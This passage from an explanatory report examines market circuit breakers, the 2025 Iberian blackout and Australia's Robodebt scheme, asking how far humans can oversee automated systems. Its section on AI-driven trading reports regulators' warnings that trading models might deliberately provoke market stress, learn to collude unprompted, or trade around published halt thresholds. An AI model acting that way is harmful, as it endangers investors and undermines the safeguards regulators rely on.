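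The new rules, which the SEC approved in September 2010 after public comment, fixed the thresholds. In an event affecting more than 20 stocks, for example, exchanges would cancel trades at least 30% away from the reference price. The rules set narrower thresholds for stocks that had their own circuit breakers.

### Price bands

Cancelling fewer trades requires preventing the bad ones. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause, on every American exchange at once, in any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% within five minutes. But a trade at a ridiculous price could itself set off the pause. A system called Limit Up-Limit Down replaced it from 2013, and prevents such trades from happening:

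1. A central data processor averages a stock's trade prices over the previous five minutes. This is the reference price.
2. It sets a band around that price. For large companies' shares above $3 the band is 5% either way for most of the day, and for most smaller companies it is 10%.
3. No exchange may execute a trade outside the band.
4. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to the bottom of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, the stock's home exchange pauses trading everywhere for five minutes. The same applies in reverse at the top.
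5. The home exchange reopens the stock with an auction, which collects orders and finds a single price at which to match them.

If a large company's shares have averaged $40.00 over the past five minutes, the band runs from $38.00 to $42.00. If a huge sell order then uses up every bid down to $38.00, the rest of the order has to wait. If no buyers appear within 15 seconds, a five-minute pause begins. This system would have prevented the trades in Accenture at one cent.

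The band moves with the average price. If the average falls to $39.20, the new band is $37.24 to $41.16. If it falls only to $39.80, the band stays the same, because the processor doesn't update the band for movements of less than 1%. The system therefore limits how fast a price falls but not how far. A stock that lost 4% every five minutes would be down about 39% after an hour, and trading might never pause.

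Bands also reduce the need to cancel trades. Markets Media describes a later plan by the exchanges under which trades inside the band would stand. An investor can look up the band before sending an order, which nobody could do with the 60% threshold.

### Market-wide halts

A separate rule halts trading in every stock when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below its previous close. The first two halts last 15 minutes and do not apply after 3:25 p.m., while the third ends trading for the day. From a close of 6,000, the halts would come at 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

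An older version of the market-wide halt rule was in force during the 2010 flash crash, but the crash did not trigger it. The S&P 500 fell to about 8.5% below its previous close that day, so the present rule would have halted the whole market for 15 minutes. It is debatable whether that would have been better, since prices recovered within minutes after the five-second pause in one market.

### Knight Capital and controls before the trade

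Price bands and halts act on prices, so they do little about a firm whose system sends far too many orders at fairly ordinary prices, as Knight Capital's did in August 2012.

Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the new orders activated a disused function that kept buying and selling because it no longer registered when an order was complete. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, which caused the same fault there. Forty-five minutes was enough time to intervene, but staff did not know which action would stop the trading.

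The exchanges then applied the 30% threshold and cancelled trades in only six stocks, leaving Knight with almost the entire loss. The SEC's *Comments on FINRA Rulemaking* records that Knight's general counsel had commented on the cancellation rules in 2010, so the firm could hardly claim to be surprised by the threshold. This is the best argument for fixing such limits beforehand, because the exchanges did not have to decide on the day whether Knight deserved rescuing, even though the loss was large enough to end its independence.

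The SEC had already adopted a rule to prevent such accidents, the market access rule, in 2010. It requires a broker's system to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and reject any that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look wrong in price or size. The broker must control these checks itself and review them regularly. Knight became the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule, paying $12 million in 2013.

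An automatic check is only as effective as the limit someone sets for it. Markets Media reports that exchanges fined Merrill Lynch $3 million after it had filed more than 200 petitions to cancel its own erroneous trades. In May 2013, with less than a minute of the trading day left, one of its traders entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko, about 12% of the stock's normal daily volume.

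### August 2015 and March 2020

On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy sent American shares sharply lower at the opening. The price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, most of them ETFs. The S&P 500 never fell 7%, so there was no market-wide halt.

The pauses probably made matters worse for ETFs. An ETF normally trades close to the value of its holdings because dealers buy it when its price falls below that value and sell the shares it holds. With some of those shares not yet open and others paused, dealers could not tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves against a loss, and many withdrew. Some funds that held ordinary large-company shares fell more than 20% while the index was down about 5%. Bands calculated from these distorted prices then triggered pauses in several funds as their prices recovered. The exchanges later changed how they set the first band of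 the day and how they reopen paused stocks.

March 2020 was the first real test of the market-wide halts in their present form. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | down 12.0% |
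| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | down 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. Trading stopped and restarted in an orderly way, and the index never fell by 13%. But the group's own members help to run the rules it was assessing, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without a halt. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which trading had stopped.

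The group found no significant sign of a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it on. China's experience was different. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5% and closure for the day when it fell 7%. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour. Regulators then suspended the scheme. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen and colleagues, offers a theoretical explanation in which the approach of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile, so the market is more likely to reach the threshold. The American thresholds are probably safer because the first two are six percentage points apart, while China's were only two apart.

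### Warnings about AI-driven trading

Trading systems in 2010 mostly followed rules that programmers had written, but central banks now worry about systems that learn their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and sell at the same time. It added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, noted in November 2025 that, in theoretical studies, trading algorithms can learn to collude without being told to. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on British regulators to run stress tests for an AI-driven market shock.

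These are all warnings, and none describes a crash that AI has already caused, but they point to a weakness in the existing safeguards. A pause works best when there are willing buyers who have not had time to enter the market. If most traders use models that draw the same conclusion from the same data, they may still want to sell after a five-minute pause. The thresholds are also public, as they should be, so a model could learn to trade around them.

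### Who writes the rules

Congress gave the SEC authority over the exchanges, and the law lets exchanges and FINRA regulate their own members. The exchanges and FINRA draft the rules on halts and cancellations, and the SEC publishes the drafts, takes comments, and approves or rejects them. This chain of delegation is shorter than the one behind aircraft collision avoidance. It also came under direct political scrutiny two weeks after the crash, in the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *Examining the Causes and Implications of the May 6, 2010, Market Plunge* (2010).

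The public can comment on these rules, but participation is limited. The 2010 cancellation rules were open for comment for 21 days, and those who wrote to or met officials included Nasdaq, the broker Instinet and Knight. The SEC heard from Deutsche Bank, the fund manager Wellington and CME, among others, about the single-stock pauses. When the exchanges proposed changes to the cancellation rules in 2014, the SEC received no comments.

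Some of this is harmless, because most savers have no view on whether a band should be 5% or 10%. But exchanges earn money from trading, and the sellers who lost most under the 60% threshold had no comparable representation. SEC approval matters because it is the main point at which somebody without a stake in the trades can object.

### What people can do during a pause

A pause lengthens the oversight window by stopping the harm while people look for its cause. The amount of human judgement it allows depends on how long it lasts. Hardly anyone could have read the E-mini's price, understood it and decided to buy in five seconds. The futures market recovered after its pause mainly because orders, many of them automated, had time to arrive. CME Group (2010) recommended similar pauses for stock markets to remedy temporary gaps in liquidity, and the preliminary report predicted that trading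 pauses would mobilise both "manual and automated" sources of liquidity.

A trader can check the news about one company in five minutes, but has less time for each when many stocks pause together. If the 471 securities that paused in August 2015 had all stopped at once, and ten traders had divided them up, each trader would have had about six seconds per security. In practice, the traders would let their software decide which ones to trade again.

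During a 15-minute halt, people can call clients, check that their systems are working and switch off a model they no longer trust. They can also conclude that the fall in prices was justified. After the halts on 12 and 16 March 2020, investors pushed prices even lower by the close.

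## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. The blackout affected 55 million people, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). Some areas got power back quickly, but restoring the whole system took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

Grid operators cannot suspend a grid while they look for a fault, as an exchange can suspend trading, because generation has to match demand from one second to the next. Much of the protection is therefore automatic. In this case, some of the automatic equipment made the problem worse, and people did not have time to use manually controlled equipment that could have helped.

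### Voltage, reactive power and protection

Voltage is like the pressure in a network of water pipes, according to Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*. Voltage has to stay within a narrow range, because too little makes equipment fail and too much can damage it.

Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, coils and capacitors store a little energy and return it twice in every cycle. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth movement of energy, which does no useful work. By convention, engineers say that coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and that capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so operators must control it near the problem.

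A power line behaves like a coil and a capacitor at once. Roughly,

net reactive power produced = *aV*² − *bI*²

where *V* is the line's voltage, *I* is the current through it, and *a* and *b* depend on the line. Suppose a line produces 100 units and absorbs 80, for a net output of 20. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 20 units, and its net output rises to 80. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up.

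Large conventional power stations can counter this by adjusting how much reactive power they absorb. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, which are big coils that absorb reactive power.

If the voltage still goes too high, protective relays disconnect ("trip") generators to save them from damage. When many generators trip, supply falls short of demand and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 cycles a second. Automatic load shedding then cuts off some customers to restore the balance.

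### From the first oscillations to the collapse

Voltage, frequency and power flows started to swing up and down half an hour before the blackout. The first oscillation began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes. Investigators traced it to the controls of a renewable power plant. Bialek says the official reports do not name the plant. The second began at 12:19, with generators in Spain and Portugal swinging against those in eastern Europe, a pattern engineers already knew.

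Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's high-voltage grid, responded with standard remedies. It reconnected ten power lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some shunt reactors. These steps stopped the oscillations, but they also raised the voltage, because the lines were more lightly loaded and fewer reactors were in use.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. The times and losses below come mainly from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a summary the panel presented on 20 March 2026, with some details from Bialek.

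| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Output from large wind and solar plants starts to fall, and small generators begin to disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz trip, with the loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces trip, with the loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
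| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, completing the separation |

The three main trips removed 2,010 MW in 20 seconds. Each trip disconnected plants that had been absorbing reactive power and reduced the current on the lines, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, put the "point of no return" at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026).

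Load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers further reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which made the overvoltage worse. Bialek reports that blocking load shedding would not have prevented the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025) likewise concluded that its defence systems had activated as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind.

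The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by overvoltage. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, says the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. The official scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so under that scale Spain had none.

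### Reactors switched by hand

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. The other 42% could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to decide to connect each reactor, and they ran out of time. Power Magazine notes that they had disconnected some of these reactors only minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip.

Their oversight window was 78 seconds, from 12:32:00 to the point of no return, or only 21 seconds counting from the first large trip.

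An operator who waited for the voltage to break its legal limit would have acted too late, because the voltage on Spain's main transmission grid stayed below the maximum of 435 kilovolts (kV) until 12:33:18. Operators did have earlier signs of trouble, as the voltage had varied significantly since 10:30 and they had connected reactors to steady it. The panel faulted grid operators for poor real-time monitoring and for identifying no risk as the voltage neared critical levels, according to Maturana and Blackburn (2026), in *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say*.

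The obvious remedy is to switch the reactors automatically. About half of the reactors in France can connect this way when the voltage rises quickly. This would probably have helped in Spain, but the panel identified several interacting causes and did not claim that automatic switching alone would have prevented the blackout.

Some of the equipment that was already automatic also performed poorly. Generators tripped while the voltage on the transmission grid was still within its legal limit. The panel found that many protection settings did not meet requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. According to Power Magazine, some settings for voltage support seemed to be the manufacturer's defaults, in which case the manufacturer had in effect made a decision that belonged to the regulator. Spain had rules for this equipment, but nobody had made sure it complied.

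### Who loses power first

Relays shed load too quickly for anyone to choose which customers to cut off, so someone has to decide the order beforehand. On 28 April the relays in Spain disconnected pumps and parts of the local networks that serve homes and businesses. In Portugal they also disconnected industrial consumers.

Stopping a pump that stores water for later is usually harmless, but the other choices are harder. A grid that has to shed 600 MW could cut off three factories that use 200 MW each, or 600,000 homes that use 1 kilowatt each. Cutting off the factories affects far fewer people but may ruin the goods in production. The inconvenience is spread more widely if the homes lose power, but some of those households may depend on medical equipment. The relays usually disconnect a whole neighbourhood at once, so they cannot leave a single house connected. Some people may keep their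 power only because they share a cable with a hospital.

The order also determines whether the same people lose power every time. Suppose the first step cuts off 5% of customers, and ten incidents over 20 years need only that step. Under a fixed order, only the same 5% lose power, ten times each. If the operator rotates the order, each customer loses power about once in 40 years. The total number of disconnections is the same, so a measure of reliability would be the same in both cases. People cut off under a published rotation could attribute it to bad luck, as Pettit's test requires, but people who are always cut off first could not.

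Under the EU's 2017 rules on grid emergencies, each grid operator proposes which users should have high priority, or the principles for choosing them. A national regulator or another designated authority approves the proposal, unless national law already settles the matter. Few customers are likely to know their place in the order.

The order made little difference on 28 April, because everyone lost power a few seconds later. But Red Eléctrica said in June 2025 that it lacked the information to assess the load shedding within local networks, so it could not confirm that those cuts had followed the plan. That would matter much more in an incident where load shedding worked and only some people lost power.

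### Voltage limits and the duties of generators

Spain allows up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, or 8.75% above the nominal voltage. Portugal's limit is 420 kV, or 5% above. According to Bialek, provisions specific to Spain allow the wider range. A wider range lets an operator use less voltage-control equipment, but it leaves a smaller margin before generators disconnect. The panel found that in Spain this margin was very small or non-existent, The Olive Press (2026) reports. Customers pay for the equipment and bear the cost of a blackout, so how much to spend on a wider margin is a political choice as well as a technical one.

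Spain also gave conventional and renewable plants different duties for controlling voltage. Conventional plants have had to control voltage since 2000 and renewable plants since 2014, according to a press note by the CNMC (2025), Spain's markets and competition regulator. But renewable plants only had to keep their reactive power within limits. In practice, they absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output. A solar plant generating 100 MW might absorb 10 Mvar of reactive power. If its output fell to 50 MW, it would absorb 5 Mvar, even if the voltage was already too high and the grid needed it to absorb more.

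Conventional plants had to respond to the voltage, but the rules did not say how fast, and plants that fell short faced no financial penalty. Some did not meet the standard for absorbing the reactive power that Red Eléctrica requested. In Portugal, by contrast, renewable plants above 1 MW help control voltage. Portugal had no voltage problem until the collapse in Spain brought down the Portuguese grid too.

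### Four years to revise a rule

Red Eléctrica first proposed new voltage-control rules in June 2021. The CNMC had doubts about the design and wanted it to fit EU electricity law, so it created a general framework in September 2022 and ran two trials. The first, launched in July 2022, showed that renewable plants could adjust their reactive power efficiently. Red Eléctrica submitted a new proposal in March 2024, and the CNMC opened a public consultation that November. It approved the rules on 12 June 2025, four years after the first proposal and 45 days after the blackout.

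There were reasons to revise the rule sooner, though it is sensible to test a rule before imposing it on every generator. The panel's spokespeople told journalists that this kind of voltage control had not been compulsory because overvoltage had never caused such an incident. But EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, found that Spain had faced persistent overvoltage, with repeated breaches of the limits and frequent disconnections. Even a quicker revision might not have been enough, because plants need time to adapt. In January 2026, seven months after approval, 334 installations had applied to follow the operator's instructions in real time, but only 35 had passed the tests.

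Most of the people who write these rules are not elected. The government set the duty on renewable plants by royal decree, within a framework of EU law. Red Eléctrica usually drafts the detailed procedures, and the CNMC approves them under powers that parliament gave it in 2013. Rules for American stock exchanges are made in a similar way.

Parliament had one clear chance to vote on the response to the blackout. In June 2025 the government issued an emergency decree (BOE, 2025) that ordered the CNMC to inspect how companies met their duties on voltage control and restoring power. The lower house voted the decree down in July. In November the government ordered a review of the operating rules through an ordinary royal decree, which does not need a vote in parliament.

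After abrupt voltage variations returned in the autumn of 2025, Red Eléctrica asked the regulator, the CNMC, for urgent changes to the operating rules (CNMC, 2025). The CNMC approved temporary measures in October and kept an adjusted version in January 2026.

### Who pays for voltage control

The main change since the panel's final report is CNMC's *Resolución de 30 de junio de 2026* (2026). It doubles the payment to generators that follow real-time instructions while producing power, from €1 to €2 per Mvarh (one Mvar for an hour), and charges them 1.2 times the payment when they fall short. A plant instructed to absorb 10 Mvar for an hour earns €20 if it does so and owes €24 if it fails to.

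Solar plants can also control voltage at night, but they have to buy electricity to do it. The payment per Mvarh for those hours is

0.05 × 1.15 × market price of electricity + €5

At a market price of €40 per megawatt-hour, this comes to €7.30. These payments and penalties are due to start within six months of the resolution's publication in July 2026.

The resolution also creates a simpler option for plants that cannot receive instructions in real time. They hold a fixed level of voltage or reactive power, which Red Eléctrica can change by email with at least four hours' notice. A plant with a fixed voltage target adjusts on its own, so people only need to choose the target. The notice period would be far too slow if a person had to direct every response in an emergency.

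The CNMC's rough estimate is that the new payments could cost consumers about €145 million a year for reactive power and €69 million in fixed payments, if 70 gigawatts (GW) of plant take part. This is less than €5 a year per resident, and savings should offset some of it as Red Eléctrica pays fewer gas plants to run just for voltage control.

The dispute about how to share the cost continues. Electricity suppliers wanted a regulated charge, which would be more predictable for them. The CNMC refused for now, arguing that this would only move the uncertainty to customers. It also acknowledged that dividing the cost by how much people use each hour may not give them the right signals, and promised to reconsider.

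The consultation on these changes lasted ten working days and drew comments from 20 companies and associations. Opponents of the rules can also go to court. CNMC's *Resolución de 15 de octubre de 2025* (2025) records that the generator Naturgy did so after the June 2025 revision, bringing a challenge before the Audiencia Nacional, a national court.

On 22 June 2026, plants able to follow real-time instructions accounted for 22 GW out of a possible 63 GW. Only 8 GW of that 22 GW came from the category that covers renewables, waste and cogeneration. The CNMC postponed the local markets for extra voltage control from December 2026 to June 2027 and left several technical questions, including how quickly some plants must respond, for a later revision.

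### The expert panel

EU law required an expert panel to investigate the blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists the panel's 49 members, their employers and the dates of its 16 meetings. The members came from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and the leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which the blackout had not directly affected. The panel published a factual report in October 2025 and its conclusions in March 2026.

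This gives the public good reason to take the findings seriously. Grid operators have always relied heavily on output legitimacy, the trust they earn by keeping the power on, so after a failure on this scale they needed someone else to explain what had gone wrong.

But the panel was not fully independent. ENTSO-E represents grid operators, and the members included one expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the CNMC. Generators and consumer groups had no seats. Excluding everyone from Spain would have deprived the panel of useful knowledge, and its criticism of Spanish monitoring, voltage limits and manual switching suggests that the Spanish members did not control the outcome. Still, a generator could reasonably object to being left out when the grid operator had a seat.

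Missing evidence was a more serious problem. The Portuguese and French operators supplied their data promptly, but the panel had trouble getting data from other companies in Spain. Some plant owners said they had no fault records, and the panel could not establish why most of the plants that disconnected at 12:33:17 had tripped. When equipment acts in a fraction of a second, its records are often the only way to find out what it did, so an operator that does not keep them cannot properly account for what the equipment did.

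The panel also had no power to assign liability. Air accident investigators usually work under the same restriction, partly because people tend to be more candid when an inquiry cannot be used to punish them. The restriction makes sense as long as another body decides who was responsible.

### The dispute over blame

The Spanish government's committee reported in June 2025 and put much of the responsibility on Red Eléctrica for failing to schedule the right mix of power stations, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. It also criticised the generators and found that plants had disconnected "in some cases in an apparently improper manner" (quoted in Balkan Green Energy News).

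Red Eléctrica disputed the charge. It said power plants had disconnected while the voltage was within legal limits, and it reported finding an abnormal rise in demand. Grid Strategies notes that both sides' reports gave inadequate voltage control by conventional plants as the primary cause. The two sides disagreed about whether Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few of these plants or the scheduled plants had not performed as required.

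There is evidence for both. Red Eléctrica decides the minimum number of conventional plants that must run each day for voltage control. On 28 April it had ten, fewer than usual, because of a fire at one plant, and a replacement did not connect in time. The ten also absorbed less reactive power than Red Eléctrica requested. The generators can reply that the rules set no response time, and the panel acknowledged that some of them might have had exemptions. Neither point excuses a plant that tripped at a voltage it was required to withstand.

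Others blamed renewable energy, which was supplying most of Spain's electricity, or the plan to close nuclear plants. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Critics often say that wind and solar plants provide too little inertia, the resistance to sudden changes in frequency that comes from heavy spinning generators. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

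Solar industry associations go further, saying in a statement carried by Strategic Energy that the law did not allow renewables to take part in voltage control at the time. That is true of active voltage control, but renewables did have the limited duty described above.

The critics are right that Spain replaced plants that could control voltage with plants it had not asked to do so. Portugal's experience suggests that the problem was Spain's requirements for the new plants. Bialek similarly argues that Spain expanded renewables without adapting how it ran the grid. He also warns that engineers do not yet fully understand how thousands of software-controlled plants behave together, so better rules may not prevent every such failure.

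The CNMC now has to decide whether anyone broke the law. In April 2026 it opened a case against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" breaches and five cases against each of the big generating companies over alleged "serious" ones. It had announced no results by August. The CNMC can penalise companies that broke the rules, but it approved the operating procedures and took four years to revise them, so it is poorly placed to judge whether those procedures or the delay contributed to the blackout.

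## Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used software to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Between 2015 and 2019, the government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed it money. The software did simple arithmetic, and elected ministers backed the scheme. Officials had four years to stop it, whereas Spain's grid operators had little more than a minute to prevent the blackout. Robodebt outpaced oversight because the government sent out far more demands than its staff could check.

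The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how this happened and made 57 recommendations. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw, reprints the overview of the commission's report, which explains the scheme in detail.

### How the calculation worked

People on Australian benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit fell as they earned more. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker over a longer period, often a whole financial year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, combined the two sets of records:

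1. Software compared the employer's figure with the earnings the recipient had reported.
2. If the figures differed, DHS wrote to the recipient, telling her to go online and explain.
3. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure equally among the fortnights in the employer's period.
4. If this average was high enough to reduce her benefit in a given fortnight, the software treated the reduction as an overpayment.
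5. DHS demanded the total and could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and then lose 50 cents of it for each further dollar they earn. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, claims the benefit from January to June, and correctly reports each fortnight that she has earned nothing.

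| | July–December (13 fortnights) | January–June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received per fortnight | None | A$500 |

Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year. DHS has no record of those wages, because she was not on a benefit when she earned them, so the software finds a discrepancy. It spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and reduces her benefit for January to June accordingly:

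500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$75 a fortnight

The alleged overpayment is 13 × (500 − 75) = A$5,525, or A$6,077.50 with the penalty. She actually owes nothing.

The result would have been correct if her employer had given July to December as the period, but employers did not have to be more precise than the financial year. It would also have been correct if she had secretly earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Her annual total would have been the same, so averaging works only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits do not have. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Royal Commission, gives the example of students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

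### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

For years before Robodebt, DHS had compared its records with tax data. Each year it picked out the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give more detailed pay records. DHS decided whether to claim a debt only after these checks.

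The government planned 866,857 Robodebt reviews covering three financial years. At the old pace, they would have taken about 43 years. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week, which would cut that to about 43 weeks.

If an officer needed three hours for each file, the old workload would have occupied about 31 full-time staff and the new one 1,600. Hiring that many would have undermined the aim of saving money. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. DHS aimed to keep its staff out of most cases. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told officers to direct callers to the website. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's complaint that staff could not check the results against evidence people had already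 supplied. The website worked so badly that DHS later had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries.

DHS also shifted the burden of proof. Previously, officers had to establish that a debt existed, but now recipients had to show that it did not, sometimes for wages earned five years earlier. DHS's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people never received the letter because they had moved.

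In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the Department of Human Services (DHS). The Royal Commission concluded that DHS should have expected about 60% of its planned reviews to produce probably inaccurate debts. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used income averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some of them probably owed something, but nobody knows how many.

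DHS withheld part of people's current benefits, took their tax refunds and sent debt collectors, who were sometimes the first to tell people about the debt. The notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the debts. Some people went without food, and the Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after DHS claimed debts from them.

### Legal advice and other warnings

The Social Security Act 1991 based benefits on what people earned each fortnight, so that they would get help when they needed it. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging income might be inconsistent with the Act. In a February 2015 memo, officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the necessary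 changes.

The law never changed. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the proposal.

| Date | Warning | Response |
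|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists report false debts, and the main welfare charities' council writes to the minister | Ministers defend the scheme |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, asks whether averaging is legal | DSS officials give him a false account of the 2014 advice |
| By mid-2018 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal reject averaging as proof of a debt | DHS corrects those debts and keeps averaging |
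| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advises in a draft that the law does not permit averaging | DSS neither acts on the draft nor has it finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for the debt in a Federal Court case, *Masterton* | DHS recalculates the debt as zero and seeks further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged tax data alone cannot prove a debt | In November the government stops claiming debts on that basis |

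The problem was public within about three months of the full launch, but the government took almost three more years to act. More reviewers or better alarms would not have helped much, because the officials and ministers who could have stopped the scheme already had the warnings.

### Correcting a decision and correcting a rule

The tribunal's rulings corrected individual decisions, which helped the people who appealed, but DHS went on averaging other people's earnings. Correcting the rule behind those decisions would have changed the result for everyone it affected, including people who never complained.

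If DHS disagreed with these rulings, it should have referred them to DSS, which could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal. The law also required the head of DSS to have due regard to the tribunal's relevant decisions when applying policy. DHS instead gathered other evidence in each case and otherwise ignored the rulings. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn that someone with the same kind of debt had won.

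An agency that cares mainly about revenue has good reason to concede individual appeals and avoid a binding ruling. Suppose it claims 100,000 false debts averaging A$2,000, or A$200 million in total. If 2% of people appeal and all of them win, the agency loses A$4 million and can still collect A$196 million. A binding ruling against the rule that produced the debts would cost it the full A$200 million. DHS took much the same approach in *Masterton*, where it could have defended averaging in court but instead reduced the debt to zero in the hope of ending the case.

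DHS did not appeal its tribunal losses. Its treatment of each case separately can reasonably be defended, since tribunal members sometimes disagree with each other and an agency can't rewrite its rules whenever it loses, but those are also reasons to appeal and get an authoritative answer.

High volume makes it hard to check every decision, but a lawyer could assess the legality of averaging once for all 866,857 cases, and several did. Such a review depends on honest information. Officials misled the Ombudsman, who examined DHS's rules in 2017 and reported that they accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of the officials, Serena Wilson of DSS, had misled him intentionally.

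Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme are about correcting rules. It proposed that the agency it mainly investigated, now called Services Australia, bring tribunal decisions on significant legal questions to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions. It also recommended that agencies release the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts, and asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

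### Refunds, settlements and inquiries

In November 2019, the Federal Court declared in *Amato* that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The government had already conceded the point, so the declaration was part of a settlement. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In November 2020, it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. The compensation came to A$112 million, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

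The claimants' lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million including costs (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. They should receive it before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The company that funded the lawsuit has gone to the appeals court over its own share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

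News reports put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Refunds and the two settlements come to about A$1.4 billion, so the higher figure presumably includes cancelled debts that the government had no right to collect.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson, but none by Morrison or the three other officials. It referred nobody to prosecutors, partly because key statements from its investigation would have been inadmissible in a criminal court. The findings do not settle whether ministers supervised the scheme properly, since a minister can fail badly at that without being corrupt.

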